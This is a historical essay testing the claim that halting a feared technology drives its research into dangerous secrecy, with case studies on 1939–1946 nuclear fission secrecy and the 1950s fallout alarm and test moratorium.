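# Public alarm, halted technologies and secret research: the historical precedents

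## The claim and how to test it

People have tried to stop many technologies because they feared the consequences or thought the work wrong. Legislatures have banned experiments, protesters have delayed power stations, funders have withdrawn money, and scientists have sometimes suspended their own research. Here, "halt" means any such stop, and "moratorium" means a temporary halt that lasts until some condition is met, such as agreement on safety rules.

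A common objection to halting a technology is that the work continues out of sight of the public and regulators, and becomes more dangerous there than it was in the open. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this case to the House Science Committee of the US Congress in April 2003. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he argued that any broad attempt to give up nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) would "only push it underground", making the dangers worse and getting in the way of the benefits.

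Kurzweil was making a forecast. Some campaign groups wanted a complete moratorium on nanotechnology, and Congressman Nick Smith accuses them of scaremongering in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. But the bill before the committee authorised federal money for the field, so there was no halt to study. Testing the claim requires looking at technologies that were stopped.

### From alarm to danger

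The claim is that public alarm causes a halt, the halt causes people to continue the work in secret, and concealment makes the work more dangerous. Public alarm means widespread fear or moral objection among non-experts, visible in the press, protests, polls or legislatures. Concealment means continuing the work while hiding it from the public, regulators or other states.

A case can look like a confirmation even when part of the chain is missing. Five questions help to find the gap:

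1. Did public alarm come first?
2. Did the alarm cause the halt?
3. Did the work continue after the halt?
4. Did the work become less visible than it had been before?
5. Did the halt cause that loss of visibility?

Dates are mostly enough to establish the order of events. Experts may worry before the public does, and they can call a halt themselves. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes how leading experimenters agreed in 1974 to suspend work on recombinant DNA, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms in the laboratory. A government may also make a project secret before anyone outside knows enough to be alarmed, in which case alarm cannot explain the secrecy.

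Finding the cause of a halt takes more research, because a ministry that has already lost faith in an expensive programme may cite public opinion as its reason for cancelling it, and protesters may take the credit. Whether the work continued depends on what counts as the same work. A programme with a new name but the same staff and purpose plainly counts, though it is harder to decide whether a different method of reaching the same goal does.

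A claim that research became less visible has to specify what it was less visible than before, and to whom. A weapons laboratory that was secret both before and after a ban did not become less visible. A project can also disappear from the newspapers while a few legislators still see its budget, or stay hidden from legislators while a foreign intelligence service knows all about it.

The hardest part is showing that the halt caused the concealment, because this requires counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened without the halt. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, distinguishes causal from critical uses of such reasoning. The two are easy to confuse here because anyone who thinks a ban was foolish has a motive to blame it for whatever came next. The best evidence is an internal document that gives the reason for the secrecy.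 Without one, researchers can look at similar work that nobody halted. If that work became secret at the same time, the halt was probably not the reason.

### Kinds of secrecy

Researchers and their employers keep quiet for several reasons, most of them unrelated to a halt. Self-censorship is the researchers' own decision to withhold results when no law requires it. Classification is a government's legal restriction on information, with penalties for disclosure. Both can happen at the same time. *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, recounts how American journal editors voluntarily held back sensitive papers during the Second World War while a government Office of Censorship ran a mandatory review.

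Commercial confidentiality protects a patent, a lead over competitors or a company's good name. Much of it is routine, as when a university agrees to delay a paper so that its industrial sponsor can file for a patent first. But it can conceal evidence of harm, even where no ban has prompted the secrecy. The Office of Technology Assessment also describes an Italian researcher whose industrial sponsor refused to release evidence that vinyl chloride, a chemical used in making plastics, caused cancer in rats. Cancers were later found in American workers exposed to the chemical.

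Another kind of secrecy is the covert breach of a ban, in which someone continues forbidden work and hides it from those who enforce the rule. Only this kind requires a prior halt, and it's what most people seem to picture when they talk of research going "underground". The other kinds can still grow after a halt. For example, a company that has been through one round of protests may stop announcing its experiments without breaking any law.

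Fear of public alarm can also lead to secrecy without a halt in between. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of an earthquake prediction for a particular area, which officials might withhold to avoid lowering property values and frightening people. Such cases involve no halt, so they can't be used to test what halts do.

Displacement is the movement of work to another country, funder or institution, and it need not involve secrecy. Suppose that a country bans the breeding of a certain modified mosquito after protests. One biologist takes a job across the border, where the breeding is legal, and publishes her results as before. Her work has been displaced. Another biologist, who stays at home, keeps his insects in a rented warehouse and tells the inspectors that he is studying crop pests, has concealed his work. If the first biologist had also kept her new laboratory secret,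 her work would be both displaced and concealed. The distinction matters because people often cite displacement as proof that a ban drove research into hiding, even though the research was publicly available.

### Does secrecy make research more dangerous?

The case for secrecy is that it keeps dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. This applies above all to dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. Even the news that something works can be valuable. The physicist Lee Grodzins, quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, observed that once people learn that a thing can be done, somebody will be able to duplicate it. The historian Joan Bromberg added that hiding the existence of a research programme is one way to keep a lead, because news of it gives others a hint about where to look.

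The first of three objections to this is about error. A committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science argued in 1965 that every study contains mistakes and omissions, and that science removes them through free disclosure and widespread checking by others. A secret laboratory has fewer people to check its results and safety procedures.

The next problem is rivalry. A government that cannot see what a rival is doing has to guess, and it plans for the worst because underestimating the rival may be the more dangerous mistake. The rival sees the preparations and does the same, so two countries can end up racing even though neither began with a serious programme. Openness stops this cycle only if each side believes what it sees, which is why so many of these arguments involve verification, the means by which outsiders check that others obey a halt or a rule.

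Finally, overseers cannot act on what they do not know. The Office of Technology Assessment discusses research on laser isotope separation, which is of military interest because it can enrich uranium. Critics of classifying this research argued that secrecy might only delay other countries in learning the method, but would discourage Americans from debating whether the work should continue.

Which side is right depends on the main danger. Secrecy helps, at least for a while, if the main risk is that outsiders will copy a method. But if the main risk is a laboratory accident or an arms race, secrecy excludes people who might have prevented it. Secrecy can therefore reduce one danger and increase another in the same project, so anyone who claims that a halt made a technology more dangerous should say which danger grew.

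### Can law forbid research at all?

Some legal scholars doubt that a ban can stop research, but their reasons suggest that research would move elsewhere at least as much as it would go secret. A national ban binds only one country, and knowledge produced abroad carries the same risks. Scientists can also move, and some prominent embryonic stem cell researchers did go where the rules were more permissive. A worldwide ban would prevent this, but governments find it very hard to agree on one. At the United Nations, every country on record opposed cloning to produce a child, but the attempt at an international ban failed because countries disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research.

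Enforcement is also difficult inside the country with the ban. Inspectors have limited means of telling what a private laboratory is doing, especially when the research is dual-use. The difficulty depends on the technology. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, points out that anyone who starts building a nuclear power plant in the United States will be noticed fairly early. A data centre training an AI system, however, may look much like one updating a search engine.

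Other objections concern the quality of the laws. Legislators have to define the forbidden work in advance, in fields that few of them know well. After Dolly the cloned sheep was born, bills in five US states defined human cloning in words that seemed to include identical twins but left out the laboratory technique the sponsors had in mind. A ban may also prevent unforeseeable discoveries, including defences against the danger that prompted it, and it tends to stay in force after the science behind it is out of date. Legislators also respond to headlines and party advantage, which makes them poor judges of where to draw a narrow line.

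These scholars would keep legal prohibitions only for the most severe and unavoidable risks, and would draw even those as narrowly as possible. For other risks, they prefer professional norms, codes of conduct, voluntary standards that scientists write themselves, and limits on publishing the most dangerous details. They reason that a scientist can escape her country's laws by moving abroad, but her reputation follows her, so her colleagues' disapproval can still affect her.

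That is plausible for people who want to publish and be respected in their field. It applies much less to a state weapons programme, whose staff may publish nothing, or to a company that answers mainly to investors. The argument also rests on reasoning and well-chosen anecdotes rather than a count of how many bans failed and how many held.

### Why nobody has a reliable count

Counting cases is hard because successful concealment leaves no public record. Historians learn of a secret programme when a member defects, an archive opens or an inspector finds evidence by chance. Until then, the programme looks from outside like a halt that everybody obeyed, so the count misses cases that would support the claim.

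The historical record also underrepresents cases that would count against the claim, because few historians study technologies that stayed halted. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, makes this argument in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. He writes that people remember new weapons and failed arms control agreements but pay little attention to machines that nobody built. Observers may also misread a state's motives and assume that a promising technology it gave up because of the risks never worked.

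Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose secret work followed ten of twenty halts, a true failure rate of 50%. If four of the secret programmes become known and historians write up only two of the genuine stops, the known record has four failures in six cases, or 67%. If only one secret programme becomes known and historians count all the other halts as genuine, the record has one failure in twenty, or 5%.

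Existing surveys of technological restraint are not random samples. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly fall on them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then pick a promising one to study. In October 2023, their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Another eleven entries were listed as plausibly meeting the same definition, including nanotechnology, the subject of Kurzweil's warning.

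Korzekwa's main lesson from the three investigated cases was that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies when enforceable regulation backs them up. He warned that he wrote with more confidence than he felt, and his biggest doubt was whether any particular actor could have captured the gains. That doubt also matters for the claim about secrecy. People who had little to gain from a technology had little reason to continue it in secret, so their compliance with a halt is a weak test of the claim.

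Maas considered a much wider range of cases. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he put his longlist at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and said that many still needed a good deal of analysis. The examples in the Verfassungsblog essay run from cancelled nuclear weapons programmes to English sawmills that investors left unbuilt for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting, cost and simple inattention account for others. Public alarm played no visible part in many of these cases, so they provide little evidence about what happens when alarm does stop something.

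Neither survey was designed to find hidden work. Korzekwa does say that governments and corporations will do things most people consider unethical if they think they can get away with it, for example by acting in secret. The best example he could think of was Soviet research on biological weapons. But a technology gets onto lists like these because nobody appears to be using it, which would also be the case if a secret programme were well hidden.

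## Nuclear fission, 1939–1946: secrecy before public alarm

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two large fragments. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of it in Berlin in December 1938, after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and the exiled physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result. Less than seven years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The Manhattan Project, which made the bombs, was so secret that few people, even at the top of the American government, knew its purpose.

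Fission is therefore an obvious example of dangerous research done in secret, but nobody had halted it beforehand. A handful of physicists who feared a German bomb began the secrecy while newspapers were writing freely about atomic explosions.

### Why one number mattered

A single fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, which is a large amount for one atom but far too little to light a lamp. Useful power or an explosion requires a chain reaction, in which each fission causes others. Neutrons trigger fission, so physicists in early 1939 wanted to know whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, and how many.

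Let ν be the average number of neutrons that one fission releases, and p the fraction of them that go on to split another nucleus. The rest escape from the uranium or disappear into nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes:

k = ν × p

If k is 0.9, one fission leads to only about ten in all before the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. With k = 2, successive generations contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 fissions, and so on, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 after n generations. After 80 generations, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions, which would use up a little under half a kilogram of uranium and release roughly as much energy as 9,000 tons of TNT, half of it in the last generation.

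Engineers can raise p by purifying and arranging the materials, but they cannot change ν. A chain reaction needs a k of at least 1, so p must be at least 1/ν. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of the response to the discovery of fission, gives the first estimates of ν as 2 neutrons per fission from New York and 3.5 from Paris. If ν were 2, half the neutrons would have to cause another fission, while if it were 3.5, 29% would be enough. The correct value is about 2.5, which requires 40%. Physicists anywhere could use a published value of ν to judge how hard a chain reaction would be to achieve.

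### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, worried about chain reactions years before anyone knew of fission. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

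Fission gave Szilard a mechanism that might work. Around the end of January 1939, in New York, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

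On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led fission research in Paris. He warned that fission might release neutrons and so make bombs possible, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

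The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days after that, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi concluded there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission. The two sides left the decision to George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist.

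While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends gathered support for their agreement. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who knew one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, cabled a proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also detected neutrons from uranium, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could make a bomb, or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

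In a cable of about 5 April, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues called the proposal to withhold papers very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported on the Carnegie work. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie result was harmless. The neutrons it described came out seconds after fission, too few and too late to drive a chain reaction. He added that the Carnegie group had promised to withhold future papers. In his final answer, Joliot-Curie said he wanted to publish at once.

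Weart pieced together the French team's other reasons from their later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, and feared they would struggle to raise money if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if everyone kept to it, they thought copies of papers passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also believed, as Fermi and Bohr did, that a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all.

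The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, written in 1945, attributes the refusal only to a letter in the *Physical Review* that an American group had submitted before joining the agreement. Weart's account is more reliable because he had the cables and the testimony of the French. It suggests that the plan failed as much because of distrust and rivalry as because of principle.

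Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and governments noticed it almost at once. According to Badash and colleagues, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. A separate German conference on 29 April decided to acquire all the uranium in the country. In Britain, a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office on 26 April to obtain uranium from Belgium. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

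Szilard had therefore been right that publication would speed up his rivals, though it's hard to say by how much. Badash and colleagues point out that several laboratories often make the same discovery independently, and both the French and Columbia groups had already found the neutrons. Silence might have delayed the German programme by months, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented it altogether.

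### Atomic bombs in the newspapers

The public could read about all this as it happened. The first front-page story appeared in Washington's *Evening Star* on 28 January 1939. By 11 February *Science News Letter*, a general-interest magazine, was telling readers to discount prophecies that experiments would blow the world to bits. At a physics meeting in late April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, could destroy the area for miles around a laboratory. One headline about the meeting included the words "earth rocked by isotope blast". A week later William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across and wipe out New York City.

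None of this led to a halt. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone raising a moral objection at the April meeting, and no organised opposition among scientists that year. Their study mostly covers scientists, most of them American, so it is weaker evidence about what the wider public felt. There was some fear in the press coverage. The Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard called fission a "diabolical discovery", and a Chicago scientist wrote a short story in which atomic explosions killed millions. But nothing in the record for 1939 resembles the protests, bills or withdrawn funding that have stopped other technologies.

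One reason was that a bomb seemed remote. Bohr thought that separating enough uranium-235 would take the entire efforts of a country, and many physicists assumed that any weapon would be left to the next generation. The other reason was fear that Germany would get the bomb first. *Scientific American* argued in July that physicists who gave up the subject would only be leaving it to the "world conquerors". The British novelist and editor C. P. Snow expected every large laboratory to reach the same results, and wanted the bomb made in America before Germany could make it. This fear was an argument for continuing the work, and for Szilard it was also a reason to do so quietly.

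### From self-censorship to classification

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists, whose country was still neutral, kept publishing for most of another year. Szilard helped prompt the government to create an Advisory Committee on Uranium, through a letter that Albert Einstein signed and an adviser took to President Roosevelt. Szilard then asked the committee to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists whose careers would suffer if they could not publish. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves however they liked, but that the government would do nothing.

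By then, Szilard was already trying to keep individual papers from being published. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to delay his calculations for a nuclear reactor, a machine that sustains a controlled chain reaction. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. When Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, Szilard asked them not to publish that either. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually asked him to keep the result secret. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication as well.

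Voluntary secrecy relied on physicists knowing which results to withhold. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner described but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private requests into a system. *The Smyth Report* dates his proposal to an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Weart places his decisive move around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent papers that might need to be withheld to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small subcommittee and told the editors whether to print them. He told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually,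 with their original dates. As France was falling to the German army, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a system six months earlier but now felt the United States was "essentially on a war basis".

Within weeks, Breit's group controlled what American physicists published on fission. The scheme was voluntary, so it was self-censorship rather than classification. It began a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

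The government developed its own secrecy rules at the same time. In June 1940 the uranium committee became part of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a new body of civilian scientists under the engineer Vannevar Bush. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, the NDRC adopted the Army's and Navy's classification procedures at its second meeting, in August. It also adopted compartmentalisation, the rule that people receive only the secret information they need for their own task. Quist attributes this rule to the scientific administrators, who wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets, although many Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the Army. The Army took over the project in June 1942 and enforced the rule more strictly.

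The historian Alex Wellerstein described the same progression to Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014): individual scientists censored themselves, then journals did so collectively, then civilian officials took charge, and finally the Army did. The people who set up the early stages thought of them as temporary. Wellerstein considers the self-censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the more famous Einstein letter, because it led to lasting institutions of secrecy.

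### Did the silence work?

The best evidence that it did comes from the carbon measurement. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. The moderator must also absorb very few neutrons, or k falls below 1. Anderson and Fermi found that pure graphite, a form of carbon, met both conditions. In Germany, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen also measured the absorption, but their report of January 1941 gave a wrong result that made graphite look unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water, in which a rare form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, and never obtained enough of it.

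Weart thinks that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and Quist believes that the German effort might have looked very different. Other historians doubt that the graphite error was decisive. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, argues that army officials learned that purer graphite might work but chose heavy water because it seemed cheaper to obtain. A reactor would also have been only a first step. A plutonium bomb required large reactors and chemical plants to extract the plutonium, and the whole American project cost about $2 billion. As late as 1941, the Americans thought that a bomb would probably take too much effort for the current war, until a British study persuaded them otherwise. So the silence probably removed one German option, but even without it, a German bomb in time for the war would have been unlikely.

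Silence also misled allies. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 preferred heavy water, and Weart says the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

The missing papers gave the Soviet Union a clue. Quist mentions a Russian nuclear physicist who noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals had printed in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. This was Georgy Flerov, who put his case in a letter to Stalin. When publication in a busy field suddenly drops, an expert can infer that somebody takes the subject seriously without knowing any results. Censors could have avoided this only by letting enough harmless papers through, and by 1941 few American nuclear physicists were free to write them.

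Soviet spies got much more. In December 1946, an American codebreaker deciphered a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *Liminal 1946* that this work led years later to the discovery of several spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from the laboratory.

The project was therefore far better hidden from ordinary citizens and most of their elected representatives than from physicists. Many American physicists had worked out roughly what was going on. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told the Senate in late 1945 that a year earlier there had probably been no physicist in the country who didn't know. An official minerals yearbook for 1943 even stated that most of the uranium supply had gone to research on uranium as a source of energy. Keeping the public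 and most of its representatives uninformed may have been partly intentional. Quist quotes Kenneth Nichols, deputy to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, as saying that such secrecy was essential to avoid interference with a command of that kind.

### A safety problem at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalisation also kept knowledge from people inside the project. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, meaning that it raised the proportion of uranium-235. Part of the process used uranium dissolved in water. Water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start in such a solution with much less uranium than a bomb needs. If workers brought too much of the solution together, k could reach 1, and the material would give off a dangerous burst of radiation.

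In his memoir *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman described going to Oak Ridge to check the risk. An earlier visitor from Los Alamos had noticed many boxes of uranium in one room. Feynman found many more on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two stores could act as one. To make the plant safe, he had to explain to its staff how neutrons behave, which was secret. He told the officer in charge that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he did so, and the officer let him go ahead.

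The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the plant's staff had learned of the danger from solutions only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. How close they came to an accident is uncertain. John Googin told Quist in 1988 that the staff already knew of the hazard and had designed their equipment for it. He said the visitor only suggested a larger safety margin, and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. His account concerns the processing equipment more than the storage rooms in Feynman's story. But on either account, safety depended on someone from another laboratory visiting and being willing to discuss things that the rules required him to keep secret.

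Szilard claimed that the same rules had delayed the bomb. He told the Senate that compartmentalisation had stopped the Americans from realising in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon. British scientists, who worked without such barriers, realised this first and told the Americans in 1941. Szilard admitted that he and his colleagues had followed the rules at first, before they realised how damaging the rules were. He later opposed them openly, and Groves kept him under surveillance, so he was hardly a neutral witness. But he had started the campaign for secrecy himself, to keep results from Germany, and the system that followed kept them from his colleagues.

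### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made the project public, and Congress had to decide what would remain secret in peacetime. The War Department's bill would have let a new atomic energy agency make its own secrecy rules, much as the Army and Navy did. Many scientists opposed the bill because it gave the military too much control. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945. Under its section headed "Dissemination of Information", researchers could share basic scientific information freely, but the government would restrict related technical information.

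By the time President Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, the heading was "Control of Information". The new section created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Almost everything about atomic energy was restricted unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

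Restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers and officials came to call restricted data "born classified", and it stays secret unless the government chooses to release it. The rule applies even to private citizens who have never seen a government document, so in principle a physicist could work out a fact about bombs on her own and break the law by telling a friend. The maximum penalty for the most serious offences was death.

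A spy scare came between the two versions of the bill. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had defected in Canada in September 1945 with evidence of a spy ring. In February 1946, according to Wellerstein, Groves leaked the case to the press. The spy ring didn't worry Groves much, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the case was useful against the scientists and senators who wanted less secrecy. McMahon's committee added the restricted data provision in April.

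Wellerstein believes that the scare made McMahon and his allies "change their tune a bit", but other pressures also favoured tighter secrecy. In January, before the leak, a witness had told the committee that basic science and practical know-how overlapped and would be very hard to separate, which undermined the distinction the original bill depended on. Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough, and Quist says that the spy news reinforced this existing worry. Meanwhile, the scientists' campaign was losing energy, and many of its members would accept strict secrecy as long as civilians ran the programme.

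Without the scare, Congress might have passed a milder law, but some form of secrecy would almost certainly have continued. The War Department's bill also provided for secrecy, and the government already had a working classification system. The scare therefore helps to explain why the law was so severe, but not why nuclear research was secret in the first place. The public feared that atomic secrets were reaching the Soviet Union, and the remedy for such leaks was more secrecy rather than a halt to the research.

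The law soon reached beyond government laboratories. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. When radioactive fallout from weapons tests began to frighten the public a few years later, the officials who knew most about it were already working under this law.

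## Nuclear fallout and the move to underground testing, 1954–1996

Fallout is the radioactive debris that drifts down after a nuclear explosion. Few civilians had heard the word before 1954, but by the end of the decade parents were worrying about fallout in their children's milk. Their alarm contributed to a temporary halt in nuclear testing in 1958 and to a treaty in 1963, after which the United States and the Soviet Union tested their weapons only underground. The move underground doesn't settle whether the work also became secret.

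### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes it as the largest American test ever, equal to about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs and far more powerful than expected. The wind also shifted, and according to *The Bravo Accident*, significant fallout reached 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon.

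The fishermen fell ill, and one died that September. By the time Japanese scientists began checking tuna for radiation, part of the boat's catch had already gone to market. The Japanese press called the fallout "ashes of death". The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that Bravo made people realise contamination could reach them through food, water and air, far from any target.

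The United States controlled access to the Marshall Islands, but it could not classify a boat in a Japanese harbour. Japanese chemists found uranium-237 in the ash, and from this the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that much of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium.

### Strontium-90 in children's teeth

One of the most worrying substances in fallout was strontium-90, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of about 28 years. Rain carried it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, the children's bodies built some of it into bones and teeth, where it could irradiate the bone marrow for years.

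Measuring strontium-90 in children's bones usually required samples from children who had died, but baby teeth could be collected after they fell out. A tooth's crown also keeps the strontium it absorbed while forming, so each tooth records exposure during that period. In St. Louis, the Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents, started the Baby Tooth Survey, with the physician Louise Reiss in charge. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library. The federal Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University, which began work in 1961 according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

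Harold Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, reported that the strontium-90 in a tooth crown was proportional to the amount in cow's milk:

C(tooth) = K × C(milk)

Both concentrations are in picocuries per gram of calcium. One picocurie is an amount of material in which about two atoms decay per minute. K depends on when the tooth forms. About 32% of a baby incisor's crown forms before birth. The mother's diet as a whole had about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did, but only around 18% of that level reached the foetus. The other 68% of the crown forms after birth, when the figure for a bottle-fed baby is about 80%. This gives

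K ≈ (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 0.8) ≈ 0.64

Rosenthal measured 0.63. He had chosen the 80% from a range of possible values, so the match is less impressive than it looks, but other kinds of teeth also followed a straight line, so anyone who collected enough teeth could check the official figures for milk.

In St. Louis, the average level of strontium-90 in incisors rose from 2.19 for children born in 1956 to 3.46 for those born in 1958. Teeth from California had about half as much. *Incisors in the heartland*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports a 50-fold increase between St. Louis children born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

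People were right that the bombs were putting radioactive material into their children, but the tooth survey measured exposure rather than illness, so it couldn't show how much harm the material would do. Years later, Rosenthal wrote that nobody yet knew what biological effects to expect from such levels.

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

In September 1956 President Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, citing "the rising concern of people everywhere" about radiation from tests. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceded that the United States could not resist popular and diplomatic pressure for arms limits without losing the goodwill of its allies and many of its own people. The History News Network quotes both statements, which are unusually direct evidence that public alarm influenced a government.

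Eisenhower announced a moratorium on nuclear testing starting on 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also stop. American laboratories had carried out 77 of their first 194 tests earlier that year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The historian Paul Boyer reports in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue.

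Some weapons work continued in secret during the moratorium. From January 1960, with Eisenhower's approval, Los Alamos conducted experiments in which chemical explosives compressed nuclear material just enough to start a tiny chain reaction. The fission in each experiment released less energy than a pound of TNT. The experiments were meant to check that a weapon would not go off by accident, and the government did not consider them nuclear tests. The public learned about them decades later. This fits the claim about secrecy quite well, although the experiments were far smaller than the tests they partly replaced, and laboratory work of this kind was already classified before the moratorium.

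The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected and was overruled. The government announced the decision only at the end of August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. In October the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever exploded. Khrushchev hid the preparations from foreign governments, but Soviet weapons work had been secret long before anyone protested about fallout.

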